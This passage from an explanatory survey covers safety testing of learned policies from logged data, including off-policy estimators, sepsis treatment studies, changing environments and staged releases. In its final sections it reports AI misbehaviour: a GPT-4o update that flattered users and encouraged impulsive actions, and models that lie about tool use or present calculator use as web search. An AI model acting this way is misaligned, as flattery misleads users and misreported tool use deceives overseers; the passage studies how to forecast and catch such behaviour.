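Pandit and colleagues instead trained a cost model on labels of "safe" and "unsafe", and it agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. These labels give costs of zero and one a clear meaning, but an 8% disagreement rate is far too high for certifying rare harms. Even if the model flagged none of three million answers, this would not show that the true rate of harm is below one in a million, because the model could have missed some harmful answers.

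### Rare harms behind a low average cost

Even with a perfect cost model, the average cost can hide rare, severe harm. Suppose model A has a cost of −1 on every answer, while model B has a cost of −2 on 999 answers out of 1,000 and a cost of 500 on the other one. B's average is about −1.5, so it looks safer than A, even though one in 1,000 of its answers is terrible.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. Ideally, the new model would be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost, a condition known as first-order stochastic dominance. B fails this condition against A because its cost is sometimes above −1 and A's never is.

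Their training method uses a looser condition. It ranks each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares them at every rank, and requires the improvements to add up to a set minimum. Ranks where the new model is worse count as zero, so B would still pass the basic version because it improves on A by 1 at 99.9% of the ranks. A weighted version can give the highest costs more weight. If all the weight is on the worst 0.1% of answers, B shows no improvement and fails. In their experiments, models trained this way gave less harmful answers than those trained with Safe RLHF, while staying competitive in helpfulness.

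*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related way to train a model to raise the average reward of its worst answers to each prompt. These methods change training, but a developer could also check the worst answers in the held-out test. The band from *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* would work without weights, since the model writes its own answers. With 4,000 test prompts, the worst 5% would be 200 answers, enough for a useful estimate. But a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers would have a 67% chance of not appearing in the test.

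## How far logged data can judge a new policy

Evaluators can test a language model by running it on prompts, because answers that nobody reads do no harm. Trying a new treatment policy on patients could harm them, so evaluators have to judge it from trajectories that another policy, called the behaviour policy, produced. How well this works depends mostly on how many decisions each trajectory contains and how much the new policy differs from the behaviour policy.

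### One match in a million

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between actions A and B by tossing a fair coin, and the candidate always chooses A. A logged trajectory is informative about the candidate only if every toss came out A. Over 20 steps, this happens in one trajectory out of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The ratio at each step of a matching trajectory is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so the trajectory's importance weight is also 1,048,576. Every other trajectory has a weight of 0.

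Suppose the candidate always earns 0.8 and the log contains 10,000 trajectories. About 99% of such logs contain no match and give an estimate of 0. Nearly all the others contain one match and give an estimate of about 84. The estimates average 0.8 across logs, so importance sampling is unbiased here, but no single log of this size gives an estimate near 0.8.

The bounds from 2015 are at least conservative when the log contains no more than one match. With no match, the lower bound is 0 or less. With one match, the standard error is about as large as the estimate, so the t-test bound is also below 0. The evaluator will therefore almost never approve a candidate on such a log, whether the candidate is good or bad.

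Candidates closer to the behaviour policy are much easier to judge. A common measure is the **effective sample size**,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is roughly the number of equally weighted trajectories that would be as informative as the log. If all the weights are equal, it is the full number of trajectories. If one trajectory has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1. For the coin-tossing behaviour policy, an effective sample of 100 requires logs of about these sizes:

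| Candidate's probability of choosing A | 20 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 220 | 11,000 |
| 0.7 | 1,900 | 5.4 billion |
| 0.9 | 2 million | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 105 million | 1.3 × 10³⁸ |

The last column has as many steps as the longest trajectories in the vasopressin study. At that length, even a shift from 0.5 to 0.7 at every step makes the candidate policy impossible to evaluate from the logged data.

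### A limit on every method

A better estimator can't always solve this problem. Suppose one lock opens only after 20 As in a row, which earns 1, while any other sequence earns 0, and a second lock is broken and never opens. The candidate that always chooses A earns 1 with the first lock and 0 with the second. But a log without 20 As in a row looks the same for both locks, so no analysis of it can tell them apart. The evaluator needs about 3.1 million trajectories for a 95% chance of recording at least one such run, and each extra step doubles that number.

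Any method needs at least this much data unless the evaluator can assume more about the problem. If each A instead adds 0.05 to the return, whatever came before, the candidate still earns 1 over 20 steps. But now about half the trajectories include A at any given step and so reveal what it earns there, and a log of 100 trajectories is plenty. The policies and the number of steps are the same, but the evaluator can now combine rewards observed in different trajectories.

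Combining pieces requires that the recorded situation include everything about the past that matters, and that the log contain enough examples of the situations the candidate would reach. With the lock, the behaviour policy always gives A a probability of one half, so it meets the formal requirement for importance sampling. But coverage is still far too poor in practice, because the log almost never contains the situation "19 As so far".

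### What the estimators gain and lose

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, so its estimate always falls within the range of the observed returns. In the coin-tossing example, a log with one match gives an estimate of 0.8 instead of 84. This method introduces some bias, and when one trajectory has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that trajectory's return.

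A step-wise version weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step. This reduces the noise in early rewards, but it doesn't help with an outcome that arrives at the end, such as survival.

Both versions need the behaviour policy's probabilities, and small errors in those probabilities also multiply across steps. If the true probability of each logged action is 0.5 and the evaluator estimates 0.45, each ratio is 11% too high, and a 20-step weight is about eight times its correct value. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that poorly calibrated probability estimates could make off-policy evaluation highly inaccurate even in a simple navigation task.

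Other estimators avoid weights by learning from every record. One approach learns how the environment responds to each action, then simulates the candidate policy in the learned model. Errors build up over the simulation. If each simulated hour has a 1% chance of putting a patient in a state no real patient would reach, about 70% of simulated stays will have gone wrong by hour 120.

**Fitted Q-evaluation** skips the simulation. It trains a network to predict the return if the agent takes a given action now and follows the candidate afterwards. For each record, the network learns to match

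reward + γ × (predicted return from the candidate's action in the next situation).

Repeated training carries an outcome at the end of a trajectory back to the decisions that preceded it.

These methods usually have little variance, but their bias may not shrink as the log grows. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship is wrong however many data points there are. A neural network is more flexible, but its prediction for an action that rarely appears in the log is still a guess based on other actions.

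**Doubly robust** estimators start from a model's prediction and use importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is

(model's value for the candidate) + weight × (observed reward − model's prediction for the logged action).

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.7 for the candidate policy and 0.6 for the logged action, which has a weight of 2 and a recorded reward of 0.5. This record then contributes 0.7 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.5. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes that the bias is zero if either the behaviour policy is known or the model is unbiased. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly for hospital records. Over many steps, the corrections contain products of weights, so much of the variance comes back, and the estimate can fall outside the range of possible returns.

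### What a bootstrap interval leaves out

Researchers often report a bootstrap interval with these estimates. It shows how much an estimate would vary from one log to another, but it doesn't reflect an error that is the same in every log.

Suppose a network overestimates a rare treatment's value by 0.2. If the evaluator trains the network once and then resamples patients, every resample contains the same error, so the evaluator gets a narrow interval around the wrong number. Retraining the network for each resample would show how much training varies, but it would not reveal an error that all the networks share.

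Weighted importance sampling can also make bootstrap intervals too narrow. If only one trajectory in a coin-tossing log matches the new policy's actions, every resample that includes it gives that trajectory's return as the estimate. The interval then has zero width, even though the estimate depends on a single trajectory.

### Accuracy on benchmarks

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) was the first detailed comparison of a broad range of estimators. Its test problems all had a short list of possible actions, and the logs covered what the candidate policies would do. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) used simulated robots with continuous movements and deliberately varied how well the logs covered the candidates' behavior. They ran each candidate in the simulator at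 least 1,000 times to find its true performance, then compared this with the estimates from logs.

One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order and around 0 if their order is unrelated to the true one. In one group of tasks, the logs came from agents that had explored widely while learning, the candidate policies had learned from those same logs, and the average rank correlation was 0.69. In the other group, the logs came from sources such as human demonstrations, the candidates had learned separately, and the average was 0.25. No method came close to perfect on any measure.

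Learned models and fitted Q-evaluation clearly beat importance sampling in the first group. In the second, fitted Q-evaluation had the smallest errors, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked the policies better. The learned model gave all the policies similar values on the tasks where it did worse, while fitted Q-evaluation severely overestimated poor policies on the tasks where it did worse. Overestimating poor policies is the more dangerous failure in a safety test because it leads to false passes.

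Accuracy has since improved. Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH-OPE*, used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which turns random noise into realistic data in small steps. Theirs generates stretches of eight steps of robot movement and joins them end to end. While generating, it favours actions that the candidate would take and counteracts the pull of the behaviour policy. A second network predicts the rewards. On three of the poorly covered tasks from the 2021 benchmark, with ten candidates each, the rank correlations were:

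| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.06 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Doubly robust | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.48 |
| Learned one-step model | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| STITCH-OPE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Joining short stretches also improves the theoretical error bound. If the candidate is at most twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take any action, the bound for these 768-step tasks contains the factor 2⁸ = 256 instead of 2⁷⁶⁸. The bound also assumes that the learned model of short stretches is accurate, so it is consistent with the lock example, where no log of realistic size would teach the model the final steps.

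Longer tasks were still harder for every method that Goli and colleagues tested. If their reported logarithms are natural ones, the typical error on the hopper task grew about fifteenfold for STITCH-OPE and about twentyfold for importance sampling between 128 and 1,000 steps. The errors grew partly because returns are larger over longer tasks, but at a constant reward per step returns would grow only about fivefold. Goli and colleagues also warn that estimates can be biased if the behaviour policy never takes many of the candidate's actions.

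A good ranking is not enough for a safety test. An estimator that overestimates every policy's performance by 0.3 ranks them perfectly, but a safety test using it would approve policies well below the baseline. On the half-cheetah task, STITCH-OPE had the best ranking but a typical error of around 0.4, on a scale where the worst candidate is 0 and the best is 1.

### The AI Clinician and later sepsis studies

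In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis trained on intensive-care records. It groups patients with similar measurements and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Its developers presented it as a proof of concept. It became the centre of a dispute over whether old records can support such recommendations at all.

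Three of the AI Clinician paper's five authors soon co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which warns about this kind of evidence. They evaluated a sepsis policy different from the AI Clinician on data from 3,855 patients and found an effective sample of only "a few dozen". Any policy that often disagrees with doctors has the same problem, and the few patients whose care matched the policy may also be unrepresentative. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that such methods are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

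According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), Jeter and colleagues argued in 2019 that training may also teach an agent to recommend dangerous treatments for very ill patients. Many of these patients die, so the usual treatments get low values, while a rare treatment can get a high value because the few patients who received it happened to survive. If half of such patients survive whatever doctors do, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all three patients given a rare treatment survive. With six such treatments, each given to three patients, there is a 55% chance that this happens for at least one.

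The 2025 vasopressin study had far more patients and a simpler decision, but agreement between doctors and the rule was still limited. Among the 2,362 patients in the outside hospitals for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, doctors started it in the hour the rule recommended for 338, or 14%. Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared care with the rule hour by hour and found that the odds of death were 19% lower when the two matched, after adjusting for recorded differences between patients.

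That result depended on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps or weighted all parts of the reward equally. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a little over 45%. Such a factor is plausible, because the records left out influences such as control of the infection.

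Doctors outside the study are cautious about its findings. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor, says the study doesn't establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argues that survival depended on how ill patients were when they got the drug, not on exact timing. If he is right, early treatment could look better than it is because late treatment often goes to patients who are already deteriorating.

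### A sepsis policy with two effective patients

A far more elaborate sepsis policy had run into the same difficulty by November 2026. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate doctors' choices among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. Every four hours, the model proposes eight treatments, and a separate network picks the one with the highest estimated value, preferring those on which its two estimates roughly agree. Survival counts as 1 and death as −1, with a small discount for time.

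On 500 held-out patients, the doubly robust estimate put the policy 0.214 above the doctors, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The policy would pass a safety test based on the lower end of that interval. But the effective sample size was only 1.9 patients, and one patient had two thirds of the total weight, even though the average stay had only about ten decisions.

Pei and colleagues report these figures and another warning sign. To limit the weights, they kept each ratio between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of the ratios. The policy's estimated value was 0.881. Taken literally, this means that at least about 94% of patients would survive, compared with 85% in the records. They say their estimates should not be read as changes in mortality.

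They also tested versions with an ordinary numerical network in place of the language model. The true value of any policy has to be between −1 and 1.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Fitted Q-evaluation (95% interval) | Effective patients out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate doctors | −0.48 (−0.82 to 0.90) | 0.58 (0.57 to 0.60) | 2.5 |
| Pick the best of eight proposals | 0.88 (0.79 to 1.00) | 0.71 (0.70 to 0.72) | 1.5 |
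| Always pick the highest estimated value | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.06) | 0.68 (0.68 to 0.69) | 1.1 |
| Favour higher estimated values | 1.14 (0.86 to 1.34) | 0.62 (0.61 to 0.63) | 2.7 |

The doubly robust estimate for the last policy is impossible. The estimate for the policy that imitates doctors is implausible, because it implies that most patients would die, although 85% survived under the doctors it copies. This policy's effective sample is tiny because the network's probabilities differ slightly at each step from those of the model that represents the doctors, and these differences multiply across steps.

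The intervals for fitted Q-evaluation are narrow, but Pei and colleagues computed them by resampling patients while keeping the trained networks fixed, so the intervals leave out uncertainty from training. In the lower three rows, these intervals don't overlap those for the doubly robust estimate, so at least one method's intervals must be missing a large error. Pei and colleagues reasonably treat agreement between the two methods as better evidence than either alone, but the methods are not independent, because the doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions of fitted Q-evaluation.

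For 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, they instead evaluated a mixture of each candidate and the doctors' estimated policy, increasing the doctors' share until the weights were well spread. The effective sample was at least 97 in every group of about 190 patients. Picking the best of eight proposals from the numerical network improved the doubly robust estimate by only 0.01, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The corresponding estimate in the first data set was 1.36. Mixing also shrinks any real gain, and the hospitals differ, so this doesn't show that the original gain was false. But there was no clear improvement where the data could support a fairly precise estimate.

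### Judging language-model agents from logs

Language-model agents browse websites, run code and carry out other tasks over many steps. Trying a new agent on real systems costs money and can do damage, so evaluating it from logs would be valuable. Importance sampling is poorly suited to these agents because each action is a piece of text, and two models can give the same text very different probabilities.

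In June 2026, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, proposed testing agents inside a learned simulation. A simulated run repeats four steps:

1. A diffusion model generates a compressed version of what the agent would see next, such as a web page.
2. A small adapter translates this into a form that the agent under test can read.
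3. The agent chooses its action.
4. Other networks predict the reward and whether the task is over.

The estimate is the average total reward over many simulated runs. The developers train the simulator only on logs from other agents, but they have to fit the adapter to each new agent.

The method also steers the simulation towards observations that would make the agent's later actions likely. A real website's response to a click doesn't depend on what the agent will do afterwards, so a perfect simulator would need no steering. The steering comes from the importance-sampling formula, but Liu and colleagues leave out the behaviour policy's probabilities because they treat them as unknown. Goli and colleagues had found on a two-dimensional toy problem that leaving these out draws trajectories back towards the logged behaviour, and they called that version unsuitable for off-policy evaluation.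 The steering did help in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Without it, the rank correlation on an online shopping task fell from 0.90 to 0.30, though this comparison used a single run.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on shopping, answering questions from several documents, household tasks and science experiments, all in text form. To get agents of different quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a trained agent's actions with random ones, then checked whether the estimates ranked these versions correctly. Rank correlations in the six comparisons ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82.

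The older estimators did much worse on average: 0.48 for weighted importance sampling, 0.10 for fitted Q-evaluation and −0.61 for ordinary importance sampling. The importance-sampling methods did worse even though they had the behaviour model's exact probabilities, which a developer often wouldn't have. A single trajectory could be around 10¹⁵ times more likely under one agent than under the other. Weighted importance sampling scored 0.90 or more in three comparisons, but Liu and colleagues attribute these scores to rounding errors with extremely small numbers.

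The average correlation of 0.82 is promising but less precise than it sounds. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of one agent, so swapping two neighbouring versions is enough to lower a perfect correlation to 0.90. One of the household comparisons had a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1.00. It is also easier to tell an agent from a copy that acts at random half the time than to choose between two competent agents, which is the usual decision before deployment. The remaining comparison is closer to that decision because it mixed versions of two differently trained agents. It covered ten policies and gave a correlation of 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.00.

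The method doesn't provide a lower confidence bound. Liu and colleagues measured how well the estimates ranked the agents, not how close they were to the true values, and they give no bound on the total error of a simulated run. They suggest ranking agents in simulation, then doing a small number of real runs with those that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart. A developer could compute a valid bound from these real runs without importance weights, but would need a safe copy of the environment to run them in.

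## When live use differs from the records (2020 onwards)

A lower confidence bound from a log describes how the candidate would have performed while the old policy was producing that log, but developers need to know how it will perform after they deploy it. Even with good coverage, performance can differ after deployment if the environment changes or people react to the new policy. The bound can also be wrong about the logged period if the log leaves out something that influenced the old policy's decisions.

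### A changing environment

Suppose an online shop's existing policy earns a steady 0.60 per visitor. A candidate would have earned 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 in the last four quarters. Its average is 0.65, so with enough data it would pass an ordinary safety test. But if the trend continues, it will earn 0.40 next quarter.

In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues replaced the average with a forecast. Their method, SPIN, has four steps:

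1. For each past trajectory, use importance weights to estimate what the candidate would have earned at that time.
2. Fit a curve to these estimates over time and extend it to a chosen future date.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's future performance and an upper bound on the existing policy's, which is also uncertain.
4. Replace the existing policy only if the candidate's lower bound is above the existing policy's upper bound.

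Each bound has a risk level of δ/2, so the total chance of error is about δ. An ordinary safety test amounts to the same procedure with a horizontal line instead of the curve.

SPIN uses the wild bootstrap, which keeps the trajectories in time order, because an ordinary bootstrap would draw them at random and lose that order. It measures how far each estimate lies from the fitted curve and, with a 50% chance, moves the estimate the same distance to the other side. An estimate 0.1 above the curve either stays there or moves to 0.1 below. SPIN then refits the curve and makes a new forecast. It repeats this many times to estimate how much the forecast could vary by chance. The resulting intervals are approximate, and their error rate approaches the chosen level only as the log grows.

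Because no method can forecast arbitrary changes, SPIN assumes that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend that the chosen type of curve can represent, and that the agent's actions don't cause the change. It isn't enough to assume only that the environment changes slowly, because small changes in the environment can cause large changes in performance. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a total shift of 0.001 in the probabilities of the next situation can change a policy's performance by up to 9.9 between one trajectory and the next, on a scale from −100 to 100.

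The researchers tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests varied with the seasons. The existing policy was nearly optimal at the start, and δ was 0.05. They compared SPIN with an algorithm that had a safety test but assumed a fixed environment. They averaged the results over 1,000 settings of each algorithm's parameters to show what a user is likely to get, rather than what an algorithm can achieve with its best setting.

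| Speed of change | Failure rate, SPIN | Failure rate, fixed environment assumed | Improvement, SPIN | Improvement, fixed environment assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A failure here means performing worse than the existing policy. The algorithm that did not account for changes in the environment failed up to four times as often as the user had allowed. It failed most often when the environment changed slowly, because its estimates could then reach the confidence level needed to deploy policies that were about to become worse. When the environment changed quickly, the estimates varied so much that they seldom reached that level, so the algorithm seldom changed the policy.

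SPIN's failure rate stayed close to 5% but went slightly over, which is unsurprising because its intervals are approximate and it reuses test data. It also lost about a quarter of the improvement when nothing was changing. The forecast alone was not enough for safety, since a version of SPIN without the safety test failed 38% to 40% of the time in changing environments. A second simulation modelled a diabetes patient whose insulin sensitivity varied. Both algorithms improved the treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5%.

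A simpler approach is to use only recent records or give them more weight. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) points out that this causes significant bias when the evaluation concerns the distant future.

A smooth curve also can't predict a sudden break, such as damage to a robot or a switch to a different group of patients. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues proposed having the user state how large the break could be, then widening the confidence band around the distribution of returns by that amount. If the band allowed at most a 3% chance of a very low return and the user allows for a shift of 5 percentage points, the new limit is 8%.

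For returns between 0 and 1, this lowers the bound on the average by at most 0.05, but it leaves no useful bound on the worst 5% of outcomes. The user also has to choose the allowance without evidence from the log, which ends before the break.

### Hidden causes

Doctors act partly on what they see at the bedside, much of which is never recorded. In a hypothetical example, a drug has no effect. Half the patients look strong to the doctor and half look frail, but their records are identical.

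| Patient | Chance of getting the drug | Chance of survival, with or without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Looks strong | 2/3 | 90% |
| Looks frail | 1/3 | 50% |

Two thirds of the patients who got the drug looked strong, so 77% of that group survived. Only one third of the patients who didn't get it looked strong, and 63% of that group survived. An evaluator who sees only the records would conclude that doctors gave the drug to half of a group of similar patients. Importance sampling would then estimate a survival rate of 77% for always giving the drug and 63% for never giving it. The true rate is 70% in both cases, and more records would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

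The bias disappears if the log contains the probabilities the decision-maker actually used. Treated patients who looked strong then get a weight of 1.5, those who looked frail get a weight of 3, and the estimate is 70%. Chandak and colleagues point out that many automated systems can supply these probabilities. Logs from these systems can therefore give an unbiased estimate even if the candidate can't use all the information the old system used.

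For human decisions, an evaluator can use **sensitivity analysis**, which means assuming a limit on the hidden factor's influence and calculating the range of performance that fits both the limit and the data. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) expresses the limit as Γ (unrelated to the discount factor γ), the largest factor by which the odds of a treatment can differ between two patients with the same records. A Γ of 1 means no hidden influence. In the example, the odds of getting the drug are 2 to 1 for patients who look strong and 1 to 2 for those who look frail, so Γ is 4.

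To judge a policy of always giving the drug, the evaluator must estimate how the untreated half would have done with it. The only evidence comes from the treated patients, and Γ limits how different the two groups can be. In the worst case for Γ = 4, each death among the treated patients counts four times as much as each survival, and 45% of the untreated half would have survived with the drug. Averaging this with the 77% observed in the treated half gives a lower limit of 61% for the policy's survival rate. The best case gives an upper limit of 85%.

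The same calculation for never giving the drug produces a range of 47% to 75%. The two ranges overlap, so the data don't show that the drug helps. The ranges narrow as Γ decreases, and they stop overlapping when it falls below about 1.9. The evaluator can then ask doctors whether unrecorded observations could plausibly change the odds of treatment by that much.

If the evaluator assumes no limit, the range for always giving the drug is 38% to 88%, since the untreated half could all have died or all survived if given the drug. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that bounds without strong assumptions can be this conservative. When the range is wide, Steier advises collecting more data about the hidden factor before trusting the evaluation.

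Namkoong and colleagues tested their method on a sepsis simulator with at most five decisions per patient. Hidden illnesses influenced only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics. The candidates either gave antibiotics at the start or didn't, and otherwise acted optimally. Antibiotics were better, but ordinary estimates exaggerated their benefit. When the researchers generated data with a Γ of 5, they could still confirm with their method that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides every weighted return by Γ, worked only up to 1.75.

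They also simulated therapy for children with autism who speak very little. In one version, a plan that adapted to each child's progress was worse than a fixed plan, but the ordinary estimate ranked it higher. With Γ set to 2, the new method correctly showed that hidden information alone could explain the apparent advantage.

These results require that hidden information affect only one decision, and that the evaluator know which one. If it affects every decision, the bias can grow very quickly. Suppose doctors made ten decisions about the invented drug for each patient. Patients who looked strong would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as frail ones to get it every time. Nearly all the records that match the policy of always giving the drug would come from strong patients, and the estimated survival rate would be 90%. Over 120 hourly decisions, even a Γ of 1.2 can make one group about 56,000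 times as likely as the other to match the policy. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that evaluations in such cases are almost always questionable.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) develops ranges for problems that continue indefinitely. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the paper replaces the step-by-step weights with ratios based on how often each policy reaches each situation in the long run. The 2020 paper demonstrates the method on a grid world.

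### Users who adapt to the policy

A policy can also change the environment in which it acts. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that does one task a day. It earns 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running wears out the motors and lowers all later returns. If each day of running lowers them by 1%, a robot that always runs earns less than 8 a day from day 24, and after 48 days its total is lower than if it had always walked. A log from a robot that always walked would contain no evidence that running lowers later returns.

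Policies can also change people. A recommender system can alter what its users like, and patients' health today depends partly on which treatments were available in the past. The people in a log have been living with the old policy. Importance weights correct for the different actions the candidate would take within a trajectory, but not for how earlier trajectories under the candidate would have changed the person. Past records can't contain an effect that appears only after months with a policy nobody has used.

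Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, can estimate such effects when the old policy sometimes happened to act as the candidate would, by giving more weight to what followed those occasions. For the robot, records from the days after a run show how much running wears down the motors, even if the old policy usually walked. OPEN uses this to forecast how performance would change with the candidate in use. It assumes that the pattern of change stays the same over time, and that a policy's recent performance and the policy in use are enough to predict its next performance.

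In simulations of the robot, a mountain car with motor wear, and air ambulances that became slower with use, OPEN forecast the candidate's performance better than methods that ignored change or treated it as external. However, OPEN multiplies the weights of consecutive trajectories, so its estimates can vary a lot when the environment changes quickly. It also doesn't provide a confidence bound. To estimate an effect that builds up over months, OPEN would need the old policy to have acted like the candidate for months, which is very unlikely if the two differ much.

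### Release in stages

Faulty or falsified records can bias a bound in either direction, and a larger log with the same faults doesn't correct the bias. Because no analysis of a log can rule out all these problems, developers often release a new policy in stages. They give it to a small share of users, compare the results with those of the old policy, and extend the release if the results are good. They keep monitoring it afterwards and withdraw it if it causes trouble.

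A staged release provides data on the candidate itself under current conditions, including users' first reactions. But it exposes real users to any harm the candidate causes, may end before slow effects appear, and reveals a harm only if somebody is looking for it.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through such a process. GPT-4o was then a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

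OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The company ran the model on stored test questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests, mostly about malicious users, and experienced staff talked to the model. Finally, a small share of users tried it in an A/B test that recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use.

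The model did well on the stored tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally, but none of its release tests measured it. The company decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

A larger trial would probably not have changed the decision, because more users would have given a more precise estimate of approval, which was the wrong thing to measure. People often like answers that agree with them, so flattery can raise the trial's ratings. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, so the trial partly measured what the training had optimised. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how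 people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI began the general release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use and users' comments had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected the problem and withdrew the update within days, but only after its general release.

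Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial for users who volunteered to give feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely, despite its public promises of "rigorous measurement".

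The new sycophancy tests address a harm that OpenAI now knows about. Giving more weight to testers' doubts is a more general remedy, because testers can also notice harms that nobody has listed. But a tester's impression that something is slightly off has no known error rate, so it can't support the kind of guarantee a safety test gives.

### Forecasts from past conversations

In 2026, OpenAI researchers tested a way to predict a model's behaviour from real past use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

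1. Draw recent conversations at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use another model to count the known kinds.
4. After release, count them in the same way in real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Like the HC-RLHF safety test, this method needs no importance weights. The researchers applied it to about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tool use and writing prohibited sexual content.

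OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. In 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 12 times. OpenAI's usual test, based on prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 7 times.

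The simulation had more trouble beating the simple assumption that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on the overall score the researchers had chosen in advance. It came closer on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which matter most for a release decision. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but they had first improved the method, when the model was already in use.

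The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was an underestimate, the more dangerous kind of error. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real set-ups, and estimate that a perfect copy of the real set-up would have kept every error to a factor of about 2.5 or less. However, they found that the search for new misbehaviour would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

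Errors of this size make it hard to use the forecasts in a strict safety test. If a developer wants a misbehaviour to occur in at most 10 of 100,000 answers and allows for another 21-fold error, the forecast would have to be below about 0.5 in 100,000. That is one in 200,000, the lowest rate that OpenAI expects the method to measure. For rarer harms, the company still relies on tests designed to provoke them.

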